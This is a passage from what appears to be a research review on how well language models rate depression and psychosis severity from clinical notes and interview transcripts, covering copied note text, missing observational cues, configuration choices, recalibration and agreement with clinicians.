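Parts of a note may describe an earlier visit. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia searched 104 million notes from one American health system, across all specialties, for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record (*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, 2022). They found that 50.1% of the text was duplicated, and almost half of the duplicated text came from a different author. The duplicated share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed paraphrases.

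Copied notes can make old symptoms look current, which can distort severity ratings. If a doctor writes on admission that a patient weeps every day, and colleagues copy the sentence into their notes for the next two weeks, a model may rate the patient as equally ill throughout, even if the weeping stopped on the third day. Copying also spreads mistakes, and Steinkamp and colleagues warn that these can become impossible to correct once there are enough copies.

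In the notes Li and colleagues used, the median share of copied text was 81%, but the model agreed with the psychiatrists about equally well regardless of how much of a note was copied. This is only partly reassuring, because the psychiatrists read the same copied sentences.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript contains only what people put into words, so some scale items suffer much more than others.

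| Item | What the clinician goes by | What a transcript contains |
|---|---|---|
| Agitation (HAM-D) | Fidgeting, hand-wringing, hair-pulling | Nothing, unless someone remarks on it |
| Blunted affect (BPRS) | Facial expression, tone of voice | Almost nothing |
| Apparent sadness (MADRS) | Speech, facial expression, posture | The words alone |
| Disorganised thinking (BPRS) | Whether the patient's speech hangs together | The words, possibly with transcription errors |
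| Hallucinations (BPRS) | Mainly the patient's account | The account, if the topic comes up |
| Poor sleep (PHQ-9) | The patient's answer | An answer, if the topic comes up |

Rating from text works worst for items about movement and facial expression, because even a perfect transcript has no evidence for them. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) used the AMDP system, a German list of 100 psychiatric symptoms. Nine of these depend on observation, including motor restlessness, mannerisms and rapidly shifting emotions. Working from transcripts, GPT-5.1 marked 63% of its ratings for these nine symptoms "not assessable", while clinicians who watched the videos rarely did so. On the BPRS, Chen and colleagues likewise found that their model was more accurate on symptoms that patients report than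 on those that clinicians observe.

Relying on reported symptoms has a different weakness, since the conversation may never reach them. Ishikawa and Duke used software to separate passages with many signs of depression from passages with few in each E-DAIC interview, then compared a classifier's output for the two. The estimated probability of depression averaged 0.42 higher for the symptom-heavy passages, even though both kinds came from the same people. A classifier that used the sound of the voice instead of the words showed almost no difference. Ishikawa and Duke point out that relying on talk about symptoms is not necessarily wrong, since clinicians do it too. But a depressed person could get a low score because the interviewer asked about work and hobbies instead of symptoms.

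Chen and colleagues also explain the low totals in their open interviews this way. In those interviews, the model most often underrated anxiety, depression, guilt, suspiciousness and hallucinations, which patients may not mention unless asked.

Some patients hold back even when the topic comes up. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* describes two patients whose clinically significant depression a model missed when it rated their writing about themselves. One tried to present a positive self-image, and the other gave superficial answers. The model identified a third patient's depression from the patient's writing about the self but not about gender.

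### Absent or unknown

When an interview doesn't cover a symptom, the model still has to record something for it. Suppose an interview with a patient, Tom, covers five of the eight PHQ-8 symptoms, and the model scores them 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. If it treats the other three as absent, Tom's total is 8 and he screens negative. If it gives each of them the average of the first five, 1.6, his total is about 13 and he screens positive. If it treats them as unknown, it can only place his total between 8 and 17.

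None of these rules is right for every text. Oyesanya and Correll observe that clinicians tend to write down what stands out rather than everything they could have noted. They add that a competent clinician is unlikely to omit psychosis or suicidal thoughts, partly because of the legal risk. So if a psychiatrist's note does not mention hallucinations, it is reasonable to guess that they are absent. That guess is much weaker for poor appetite, or for any symptom that an interview did not cover.

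In Lin's study, telling models to score undiscussed symptoms as absent lowered the median share of people they flagged by 27 percentage points. Researchers do not always specify how a model should score symptoms the text doesn't mention. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* had a model rate "documented symptoms" from 0 to 10, with 0 for no symptoms and no code for missing information. A note that omits sleep could then get the same score as one that records good sleep. Severity scores could also rise without any patient getting worse if software that drafts notes from recorded visits makes those notes more complete.

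The AMDP lets raters mark a symptom "not assessable" instead of guessing, but they disagree about when to do so. Lenz and colleagues compared the clinicians' most common ratings with those of three senior experts. In 44 of the clinicians' 69 errors, they had rated a symptom as present or absent when the experts considered it not assessable. GPT-5.1 did the same in 33 of its 84 errors. In another 28, it marked a symptom "not assessable" when the experts considered it absent, which the clinicians did only three times. Similarly, in *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), most disagreements between two psychiatrists were about whether a note contained enough information for a diagnosis.

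### Checks for leakage

The simplest way to check an interview for leakage is to give the model only the interviewer's speech. If its scores still predict the label, the questions carry information about it. The model may not use this information when it has the whole conversation, so researchers should also compare its accuracy on the full dialogue with its accuracy on the participant's words alone. Adding the questions may improve accuracy through leakage, but also by providing context, since "yes, every night" means little without the question.

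Even if one model cannot predict the label from the interviewer's questions alone, another might find a pattern in them. The participant's words can also reveal treatment history, for example when someone mentions having stopped therapy as a teenager. Deleting the questions from the transcript does not remove the interviewer's influence, because the questions determine what people talk about.

Researchers can delete the diagnosis, any words about severity and the closing assessment from a clinical note, then have the model rate it again. A large drop in agreement suggests that the model relied on the clinician's written opinion, although the deleted passages may also have contained symptoms mentioned nowhere else. If agreement changes little, the symptoms may have been enough, or the rest of the note may still reveal the clinician's opinion, for instance through a plan to admit the patient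 to hospital.

*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that the common practice of replacing diagnostic terms with a placeholder made the diagnosis easier for simple text classifiers to predict. Their accuracy on patient summaries rose from 49.1% to 52.5%, probably because the number and position of the placeholders showed how often and where the diagnosis had appeared. Deleting the terms outright gave an accuracy of 49.5%. For large language models, the choice between a placeholder and deletion made little difference.

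## How a model becomes a rater and how its settings change the score

Two researchers can have a language model rate the same transcript and get different scores, because they may choose different models, prompts, answer formats and ways of converting the answer into a number. Each combination of these choices is a configuration, and the difference in score between two configurations can be as large as the difference between two patients.

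### From transcript to score

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) followed the usual steps in *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*. They gave three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) the transcripts of psychiatrists' interviews with 101 cancer patients. The prompt (the instructions sent with the text) instructed each model to act as a psychiatrist specialising in cancer care. It defined a scale from 0 to 3 by how often a symptom occurred, how long it lasted and how much it interfered with the patient's life over the past one to two weeks. Where the evidence was unclear, the model was to give the lower score. Each model rated 39 items in a fixed, machine-readable format, with a short reason for each rating. Kim and colleagues summed the item scores and counted any item scored 2 or more as clinically significant.

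Several of these steps were judgment calls. Before settling on this prompt, Kim and colleagues tried describing each score separately for every symptom, and they also tried showing the model only the excerpt about the symptom in question. Even with the final prompt, the scores depended on the model. Claude and Gemini gave patients significantly higher totals than the psychiatrists did, while GPT-4o did not.

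Some scales need more explanation in the prompt than others. In the published version of their BPRS study, *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* (2026), Chen, Horga and Escola report that their model could not reliably list the 24 items until they added the interviewer manual to the prompt. Vail and colleagues improved absolute agreement by adding clinicians' scoring conventions. Chen and colleagues also found that seemingly harmless wording changes could strongly affect their model's scores. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), Xu and Hu found that GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B underestimated depression more often with Chinese prompts than with English ones.

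The researcher can ask for each item separately or for the total in one go. Either way, the model has to return something usable, which small models don't always do. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model gave valid answers for only 30% of the ratings before the researchers repaired its output, compared with 100% for a model with 70 billion parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

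### Reading the answer

Before a language model writes its next word or digit, it calculates a probability for each possible continuation. Suppose the item is poor sleep, and the model assigns a probability of 10% to the answer 0, 40% to 1, 35% to 2 and 15% to 3. One way to score the item is to take the most likely answer, which is 1. Another is to average all four answers, weighted by their probabilities:

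$$0(0.10) + 1(0.40) + 2(0.35) + 3(0.15) = 1.55$$

If all eight PHQ-8 items had these probabilities, the total would be 8 by the first method, a negative screen, and 12.4 by the second, a positive one.

The weighted average keeps information that the single answer discards, such as whether 2 was a close second. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on a different task, judging which of two chatbot responses people preferred. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scoring from the whole distribution usually works better.

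The advantage shrinks if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning usually favors one score, which then gets most of the probability. In a study by Wang and colleagues, the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities was less than half as wide with reasoning as without. Researchers who can see only a model's text can instead run it several times and combine the answers. Lenz and colleagues, for example, ran GPT-5.1 three times and took the majority answer.

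### 880 raters for the same interviews

Most studies report one or a few configurations. Lin tested 880 configurations on the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews, using participants' PHQ-8 scores as the reference standard. These configurations used 11 open-weight models from six developers, ranging from about 1 billion to 21 billion parameters.

Each model received either the participant's words or the whole conversation. There were five instructions:

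- complete the PHQ-8 on the participant's behalf
- rate the participant as an experienced psychiatrist
- rate only symptoms the participant explicitly reports, and treat the rest as absent
- answer as if you were the participant
- use every cue, including tone and what the participant avoids talking about

Lin's software ended each prompt with a cue such as "Answer:" and read off the probability of each option, without having the model write an answer. For individual symptoms, the options were digits from 0 to 3, letters from A ("not at all") to D ("nearly every day"), or the same letters in reverse. Lin scored each symptom by the most likely option and by the probability-weighted average, then summed the eight items. Five instructions, three sets of options and two scoring methods gave 30 ways to score a transcript. Asking directly for the total, with five instructions and two scoring methods,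 added 10 more. Using two versions of the transcript and 11 models brought the number to 880.

These raters varied in how well they ranked participants, with AUCs from 0.34, which is worse than guessing, to 0.88, and a median of 0.75. The share of participants they flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, while 30.2% had screened positive on the questionnaire. No participant got the same decision from all 880 raters. Half of the raters flagged one participant whose PHQ-8 score was 5, well below the threshold of 10.

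Lin discarded the bad raters, keeping the 540 with an AUC of at least 0.70. Two of these raters, drawn at random, would still make opposite decisions about the same participant 40% of the time, compared with 50% if every rater had tossed a coin.

Disagreement fell to 12% among the 75 raters whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70. But a clinic can identify those raters only if it already has questionnaire scores for its patients. When Lin instead chose 44 configurations that looked clinically sensible, without checking their accuracy, disagreement was 31%.

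Lin then repeated the procedure on the 86 additional interviews in E-DAIC. Their transcripts contained only the participants' speech, so there were 440 raters. Those with an AUC of at least 0.70 again disagreed 40% of the time.

### How much of the variation comes from the patient

Generalizability analysis divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. Suppose one model gives Ana 12 points and Ben 8, and a second model gives Ana 18 and Ben 14. Both models score Ana 4 points higher than Ben, which is a difference between the patients, and the second model scores each patient 6 points higher than the first does, which is a difference between the models. If the second model had instead given Ana 14 and Ben 18, the models would rank the patients in opposite orders, and the variation would include an interaction between patient and model.

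Lin applied this analysis to the 330 raters that summed weighted averages for the eight items.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model combined with answer format | 15.8% |
| Stable differences between participants | 10.5% |
| Participant combined with model | 8.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Everything else | 22.0% |

A clinic wants scores to reflect stable differences between participants, but the choice of model contributed almost three times as much to the variation in scores. In the new interviews, the model accounted for 26.2% of the variation and participants for 13.0%. The result did not depend on one unusual family of models, since the model's share remained at least 1.9 times the participants' share whichever developer Lin left out.

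However, much of the variation between raters is in their overall level. Some models give everyone higher scores, and a clinic can correct for these offsets. The dependability coefficient, $\Phi$, counts offsets as error and extends the absolute-agreement ICC to several sources of error at once, here models, wordings and answer formats. The generalizability coefficient, $E\rho^2$, does the same for the consistency ICC, so it ignores offsets. For one model, one wording and one answer format, averaged over both versions of the transcript, $\Phi$ was 0.11 and $E\rho^2$ was 0.37. Averaging over all the models, wordings and formats raised them to 0.55 and 0.85. Offsets therefore explain much of the poor agreement between single raters, but an $E\rho^2$ of 0.37 means that one rater's ranking of participants is also a poor guide to another's.

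### Offsets, answer letters and silence

A rater's offset largely determines how many people it flags. Across Lin's 880 raters, a curve based on the offset alone explained 91% of the variation in the share flagged. Part of this relationship is built in, because both numbers come from the same scores. Near the middle of the curve, raters flagged another 13 people per 100 for each extra point of over-rating.

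Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had similar AUCs (0.81 and 0.80), but Qwen was stricter and would flag 24 of every 100 people, compared with 80 for Mistral. Of the 30 people per 100 with a positive PHQ-8 screen, Qwen would miss 14 and Mistral would miss 1. But Mistral would also flag 51 people who screened negative, compared with 8 for Qwen.

Some choices with no clinical meaning shifted the scores. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share flagged by a median of 21 percentage points across models, and by up to 85 points. Digits worked better than letters in either order. The median AUC of summed ratings was 0.78 with digits, 0.71 with letters and 0.66 with reversed letters.

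The instruction to rate undiscussed symptoms as absent, which lowered the share flagged by 27 points, differs because it changes the rater's task. It has a large effect because these interviews leave many symptoms unresolved. *EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of language models to judge whether a transcript contained enough evidence to score a given symptom as present or absent. The panel found enough evidence for 1.9% of participant-symptom pairs in E-DAIC, compared with 74.1% in a set of Chinese psychiatric interviews scored on the HAM-D. The criteria were strict, since evidence had to fall within the questionnaire's time window and calling a symptom absent required evidence against every part of it. Looser criteria would give a higher figure, but the rule for undiscussed symptoms would still determine many item scores.

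The software that runs a model can also affect its ratings. When Lin reran Qwen2.5 7B in a compressed form with a different software library, a median of 21% of screening decisions changed. A clinic that follows a patient for months could mistake the effect of such an update for a change in the patient.

### How many people and which people

Two raters may disagree about how many people to flag, which people are most ill, or both. The invented scores below show how these two kinds of disagreement differ.

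| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 15 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Flagged at 10 or more | both | both | Rater 2 | Rater 2 | neither | neither |
| Two highest scores | both | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | neither | neither | neither |

With a threshold of 10, Rater 2 flags everyone Rater 1 flags and adds C and D, so they disagree only about how many patients to flag. If the clinic has only two appointments and gives them to the patients with the highest scores, Rater 1 selects A and B, while Rater 2 selects A and C. Raising Rater 2's threshold to 15 would correct the number of referrals, but Rater 2 would still score C above B.

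For any two raters, Lin splits the disagreement in the same way:

$$P(\text{disagree}) = |p_1 - p_2| + 2\min(q_1, q_2)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of people each rater flags, $q_1$ is the share only the first rater flags, and $q_2$ is the share only the second flags. The first term is the disagreement that is unavoidable when two raters flag different numbers of people. It made up about 38 percentage points of the 40% disagreement among raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, because the lenient raters flagged nearly everyone the strict ones did, plus others.

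Raters can also rank participants differently, which differences in threshold can hide. Lin therefore had each rater select the same number of participants, equal to the number who had screened positive on the questionnaire. Among raters that scored by the weighted average, any two that each had an AUC of at least 0.70 still made opposite decisions on 18% of participants. Each left out 30% of the people the other had selected. People with few or no symptoms had accounted for almost half of the disagreement at the threshold of 10, but raters now rarely disagreed about them. The disagreement shifted to people with moderate or severe scores, whom a clinic would least want to overlook.

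The next table shows the median share of decisions that changed when Lin altered one setting and kept the others fixed.

| Setting changed | With a threshold of 10 | Selecting equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 35% | 25% |
| One overall total instead of a sum of symptoms | 24% | 15% |
| Unmentioned symptoms rated absent | 21% | 14% |
| Answer letters reversed | 20% | 21% |
| Letters instead of digits | 13% | 15% |
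| Whole conversation instead of participant's words | 11% | 17% |
| Role of a psychiatrist | 7% | 8% |
| Most likely answer instead of weighted average | 4% | not tested |

Assigning the model the role of a psychiatrist, as prompts in this field often do, made little difference. The scoring method also made little difference, so the invented patient whose total moved from 8 to 12.4 is unusual.

### Recalibration with 40 patients

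If offsets cause most of the disagreement, a clinic could ask some of its patients to fill in the questionnaire and use their scores to reset the threshold. Lin simulated this by drawing 40 participants at random and using their PHQ-8 scores to select raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 and adjust those raters. Lin then tested the raters on the remaining participants, repeated the process 200 times, and compared several ways of adjusting the raters.

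| Method | Disagreement between raters | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment (threshold of 10) | 40% | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| Flag the same share as the questionnaire did | 20% | 75% | 56% | 84% |
| Convert scores by linear regression | 16% | 75% | 42% | 91% |
| Keep at least 80% of the known positives | 27% | 68% | 78% | 68% |

Matching the share of positives raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement, to one person in five. The results in the 86 new interviews were almost the same, with accuracy rising from 59% to 75% and disagreement falling from 40% to 21%. The remaining disagreement is about as large as when all raters select equal numbers of people, which makes sense because moving a threshold does not change the ranking.

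The gain in accuracy is less impressive next to a simple baseline. Since 30.2% of participants screened positive, a rule that flagged nobody would be correct for about 70% of them. The unadjusted raters did worse than that on average, and the recalibrated ones beat it by 5 percentage points. Recalibrated raters also missed more people who had screened positive. Median sensitivity fell from 83% to 56% with the matched threshold and to 42% with linear regression, the method with the least disagreement. A clinic that mainly wants to avoid missed cases might prefer the last row of the table, despite its lower accuracy.

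For a clinic that only wants to know how many of its patients are depressed, the model's ratings added very little to the 40 questionnaires. Including the ratings of everyone else narrowed the 95% interval for the share of positives from about 27 percentage points to about 25.

Recalibration also has to work when the interview setting changes. When Lin subtracted offsets measured in the original interviews from scores in the new ones, the median share flagged fell from 51% to 23%, well below the 34% who had screened positive. Thresholds set to match the share of positives in the original interviews worked better, flagging 37%.

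Another option is to use many recalibrated raters and leave the disputed cases to a clinician. A majority vote classified 78% of participants correctly, compared with 75% for a single rater. Deciding only the cases on which at least 80% of raters agreed raised accuracy to 86% and covered 71% of participants. But most of these cases were easy negatives. On average, they included only 24 of the 45 people with a positive screen, compared with 82 of the 104 without one.

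Lin added the recalibration and "how many versus who" analyses after seeing the results for the new interviews, so they are exploratory. Lin had registered in advance a prediction that recalibrating scores with 40 labels would at least halve the range in the share of people flagged, but the range shrank only from 100 percentage points to 58.

### Internal consistency and validity

Without questionnaire scores, a clinic might look for signs that a rater is at least consistent. A standard measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who score high on one item also score high on the others:

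$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of item $i$ and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ the variance of the total. Lin's raters had a median alpha of 0.91, which most researchers would consider excellent. But the correlation between alpha and AUC across raters was 0.02, and −0.06 in the new interviews. If a model forms one overall impression of a person and gives all eight symptoms a similar score, alpha will be high whether the impression is right or wrong. Alpha was more informative when Lin compared configurations of the same model (median correlation 0.51), but it could not be used to choose between models.

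Agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt on one model can overstate a rating's reliability, because it leaves out variation between prompts and models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of short written requests by language learners. Repeated runs of one configuration agreed almost perfectly (0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the generalizability coefficient for a single rating was only 0.74 once other models and prompts counted as sources of error. Five runs of the same configuration raised it to 0.78, while one run each of two prompts on two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the amounts of variation in the simulation, so these figures do not describe any real model.

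Rewording the instruction is a better test. In Lin's data, agreement between a rater's scores under different wordings correlated with AUC at 0.71. Low agreement is a warning sign, but high agreement is not a way to find the best rater, because choosing each model's most stable configuration did no better than a plain default that used the questionnaire's own wording, digits, the participant's words and the weighted average.

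A rater can also rank people well on the PHQ-8 while measuring something broader than depression. Only 4% of Lin's raters had a significantly higher correlation with the PHQ-8 than with the PTSD questionnaire. The two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.84 in this sample, so a large difference was unlikely for any rater. But the raters were more likely to flag people below the depression threshold if they had more trauma symptoms than others with the same PHQ-8 score, and they flagged talkative people more often than PHQ-8 scores predicted.

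### Larger models and written reasoning

Lin's raters differ from the models a clinic would probably use in late 2026. The licence for the interviews required Lin to process them locally, which ruled out the leading commercial models, and none of the raters wrote out reasoning before answering. Larger models ranked participants better (the correlation between size and AUC was 0.82), but even for the largest, the share of participants flagged varied by tens of percentage points depending on the other settings.

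The 40% figure also depends on which configurations are included. Lin's grid is deliberately broad and includes very small models and reversed letters, which no careful clinic would choose. With one sensible configuration per model, disagreement at the threshold was 32%, and it was 25% when all raters selected equal numbers. These figures are better estimates of how often two clinics would disagree if they used different models. No clinicians rated the same transcripts, so it is unknown whether these rates are high by human standards.

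No reply to Lin appears to have been published by early December 2026, but there is some evidence on newer models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) found that context and modelling choices, including reasoning effort, affected the accuracy of 11 models. In *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, Xinkai Chen (2026) compared three prompts for Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B on Reddit posts that annotators had labelled for severity. The first prompt asked for a severity label straight away, and the second asked the model to reason in writing first. The third asked only which of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms the post showed, and a counting rule turned the answer into a label. Chen tested one version of the rule with thresholds from the diagnostic criteria and another with thresholds fitted to 600 labelled posts. The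 table gives weighted kappa on 706 posts from one of two collections.

| Model | Direct label | Reasoning first | Symptom count, fixed rule | Symptom count, fitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The prompt still matters a lot for frontier models. As in Lin's study, much of the difference is in how high the ratings are overall. When asked directly, the models rated 47% to 77% of posts above their label. Reasoning cut this to between 18% and 24% for the two larger models on this collection, but DeepSeek then missed 42 of the 56 severe posts, up from 16.

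Resetting the level does not fully explain why reasoning helps, though. When Xinkai Chen used the 600 labelled posts to adjust DeepSeek's direct labels, kappa rose only to 0.33, compared with the 0.50 DeepSeek reached by reasoning without any labelled posts. On the second collection, which came from mental health forums, the adjusted direct labels did about as well as reasoning.

A more permissive version of the symptom prompt led DeepSeek to find 60% more symptoms, but kappa with the fitted rule fell only from 0.53 to 0.51. When the same prompt was run twice, the two larger models gave 15% and 19% of posts a different label if the label came from written reasoning, compared with 3% and 4% if it came from the symptom count.

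These are short posts with annotator labels, so they cannot show how often two frontier models would disagree about a patient after a full interview. Measuring that would require a grid like Lin's, using current models that reason before they score and clinicians who rate the same transcripts.

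## Agreement with clinicians' ratings of interviews

When a clinician interviews a patient and fills in a scale, researchers can have a model score the transcript and compare its scores with the clinician's. Both sets of scores are based on the same conversation, although only the clinician sees and hears the patient. Models have come close to clinicians' totals when the interview covered the scale item by item, but have done much worse when the interview had another purpose.

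### Interviews that follow the scale

*LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2025) used 236 interviews with 140 people who had a serious mental illness. In each half-hour interview, a trained research assistant worked through the MADRS and short scales for psychosis and mania, and scored the answers. The model, Qwen 2.5 72B, first sorted the conversation by MADRS item. It then scored each item from the matching questions and answers, using a prompt with the item's definition and an example for every possible score. Its total score differed from the research assistant's by an average of 3.7 points out of 60. When the model received the whole transcript instead of the matching passages, the average difference was 4.9 points.

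In April 2026, a new version of *LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues) extended the test to 25 open models and 541 sessions with 277 inpatients, using 5,804 item and total scores. When item scores were added up, 20 of the 25 models came within 5 points of the assistants' totals on average. The other five all had 8 billion parameters or fewer. A Qwen model with only 14 billion parameters had the smallest error, 3.6 points. The choice of model mattered far more in Lin's study of the DAIC-WOZ interviews. One likely reason is that a MADRS interview asks about every symptom on the scale, so the model has less to infer.

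Asking the models for a single total worked less well than asking them to score each item. The average error of Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 3.8 to 5.5 points, and that of QwQ, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, rose from 4.0 to 21.1. Kebe and colleagues counted each unusable answer as an error of 60 points, but this accounts for only about 4 of QwQ's 21 points. They conclude that models combine items poorly, even when they write out the sum. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the models scored items from short, relevant passages and totals from the entire interview.

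Kebe and colleagues call an average error below 6 points "clinically acceptable", a limit they take from research on changes in patients' MADRS scores. But even an average error of 3.6 points, which is within this limit, means that nearly one patient in five gets a total more than 6 points off, if the errors follow a normal curve centred on zero. Errors also tended to grow with severity. The better models had an F1 of 0.86 to 0.88 for identifying who scored 20 or more, the start of moderate depression. Flagging everyone would have given 0.66, since about half of the sessions scored 20 or more.

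Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*, trained a small German language model on labelled MADRS interviews. They used 65 interviews with 44 patients from a psychiatric hospital in Zurich and added 61 invented interviews, which researchers wrote partly with ChatGPT, to supply scores that were rare among the patients. The trained model matched the clinicians' score exactly 35% to 49% of the time, depending on the item, and came within one point 79% to 88% of the time. The invented interviews had spread the scores almost evenly from 0 to 6, so always answering 3 would have come within one point only about 43% of the time.

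The model had clearly learned something, but its accuracy on new patients is probably lower than these figures. The test data included invented interviews, which are likely to be easier to rate than real patients' answers because they were written to illustrate a score. Weber and colleagues also interviewed 21 patients twice, and a patient's two interviews could be split between the training and test data. The 75% reduction in errors reported in the abstract is relative to the untrained model, which gave every patient a 0 on every item.

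When a model and a clinician disagree about a real interview, the clinician may be wrong. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, avoided this problem by using acted patients. Three senior psychiatric nurses wrote ten scripts with intended scores on the 21-item Hamilton scale, with totals from 2 to 27. One nurse played the patient while another expert rated the interview without seeing the intended scores. GPT-4o then scored each transcript three times, and Chang and colleagues averaged the scores. The absolute-agreement intraclass correlation with the intended scores was 0.974 for GPT-4o and 0.992 for the human experts.

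The wide range of totals among only ten patients raises both ICCs. The experts had a further advantage because some of them had also written the patient scripts. The gap looks larger in points, with the experts' totals within 2 points of the script and GPT-4o's off by up to 6. Some of GPT-4o's errors were clerical, and ordinary software could prevent them. It added up the items wrongly in 10 of 30 scorings, and five times it gave 3 points on an item with a maximum of 2.

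Vail and colleagues used 204 interviews, 121 with patients from outpatient eating disorder services, most of whom had mild depressive symptoms, and 83 with patients from a depression study. On the Hamilton depression scale, four of the five models had higher absolute agreement with clinicians in the eating disorder group. Gemini 3 Pro's ICC was 0.89 in that group and 0.65 in the depression group, with average errors of 2.2 and 4.9 points.

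The reference standard was probably also better in the first group, since it was the median score of at least two clinicians, while most interviews in the second group had only one clinician's score. However, the patients and the order of the questions also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the labels.

Kim and colleagues used interviews with Korean cancer patients that also covered a fixed list of symptoms. Psychiatrists scored the 39 items in an app as they talked to the patient. GPT-4o gave exactly the same score on 84% of the 3,931 ratings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 80% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 79%. However, 54% of the psychiatrists' scores were 0, so always answering 0 would have matched that share. Along with the full transcript, the models received the passage during which the psychiatrist had scored each symptom. They would not have this help in a clinic without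 a psychiatrist.

### Interviews with another purpose

In the study by Chen and colleagues, the model had to score patients at high risk of schizophrenia on the BPRS, using interviews that did not follow that scale. Clinicians assessed the 409 patients on the BPRS separately from the recorded interview, so they could have based a score on something the patient never mentioned in the transcript. This may be one reason the model's correlation with the clinicians' totals in English was only 0.58 for PSYCHS interviews and 0.39 for open interviews. PSYCHS interviews at least include systematic questions about some BPRS symptoms, such as hallucinations and unusual beliefs.

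Language mattered less than the type of interview. The correlations were 0.54 for the PSYCHS and 0.53 for open interviews when the instructions were in English and the transcripts were in other languages, mostly Spanish and Korean.

For 153 patients with interviews at two or more times, Chen and colleagues compared the model with a simple rule that repeated the clinician's previous score. The rule had a root mean square error of 7.2 points. The model's error was larger when it rated the new interview on its own, and still larger than the rule's when it also had the transcript of the previous interview. It beat the rule only when it also received the previous score. With both the previous transcript and the previous score, its error was 6.3 points. A model might therefore help a clinic update a clinician's earlier rating, but in this sample it was a poor substitute for a clinician's rating.

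Lenz and colleagues tested a much wider range of symptoms, but on only three interviews. A trained actor improvised a patient with depression, one with mania and one with schizophrenia, each talking with a psychiatrist for about half an hour. Ten models rated all 100 symptoms of the AMDP system from the transcripts, and 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, gave their ratings after watching one or more of the videos. A panel of three senior psychiatrists took about three hours per video to agree on the correct ratings.

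The main outcome was whether a symptom was absent, present or not assessable, so a model got full credit for correctly rating a symptom "present" even if it misjudged its severity. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most accurate models, each with 72% of ratings correct, compared with 68% for the average clinician.

| Acted patient | GPT-5.1 | Average clinician | Range among clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
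| Depression | 81% | 79% | 36–89% |
| Mania | 76% | 68% | 37–83% |
| Schizophrenia | 60% | 58% | 36–79% |

None of the three differences between GPT-5.1 and the average clinician was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Lenz and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 for this comparison because it had done best on the same three interviews. They acknowledge that this inflates its accuracy and call the results "exploratory upper bounds".

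### The items that fail

Apparent sadness had the largest average error of any MADRS item, or tied for the largest, in 17 of the 25 models that Kebe and colleagues tested in 2026. The research assistants asked patients what other people had noticed about how they looked, but the answers do not seem to be enough for most models to rate the item accurately.

Weber and colleagues left this item out, and Vail and colleagues dropped the Hamilton items for slowed movement, agitation and anxious behaviour during the interview. Their results therefore apply to shortened scales. Somebody would have to score the missing items before a clinic could compare the total with the usual thresholds.

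In the schizophrenia interview, GPT-5.1 correctly rated none of the nine symptoms that depend on observation. When Lenz and colleagues excluded them, its accuracy rose from 60% to 66%. Better questions do not seem to help with such symptoms. Chen and colleagues found that PSYCHS interviews produced more accurate ratings than open interviews for symptoms that patients describe, but the type of interview made no difference for symptoms that clinicians observe.

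On the Hamilton item for slowed speech and movement, however, GPT-4o agreed more closely with the scripts that Chang and colleagues used (ICC 0.84) than the experts did (0.64). With only ten patients, this difference may be due to chance. The transcripts also preserved pauses and hesitations, which may have given the model some of the evidence that a plain transcript lacks.

Models also misrate symptoms that a patient can easily put into words. GPT-4o gave all ten acted patients a 0 for weight loss, although the scripts varied and the experts scored every patient correctly. Models repeatedly have trouble with sleep too. In the first version of *LLAMADRS*, the average error for reduced sleep was 0.84 points, more than twice the 0.38 for reduced appetite. All five models in the study by Vail and colleagues tended to score insomnia too high, and GPT-4o's out-of-range scores were on the insomnia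 items and one item for general physical symptoms.

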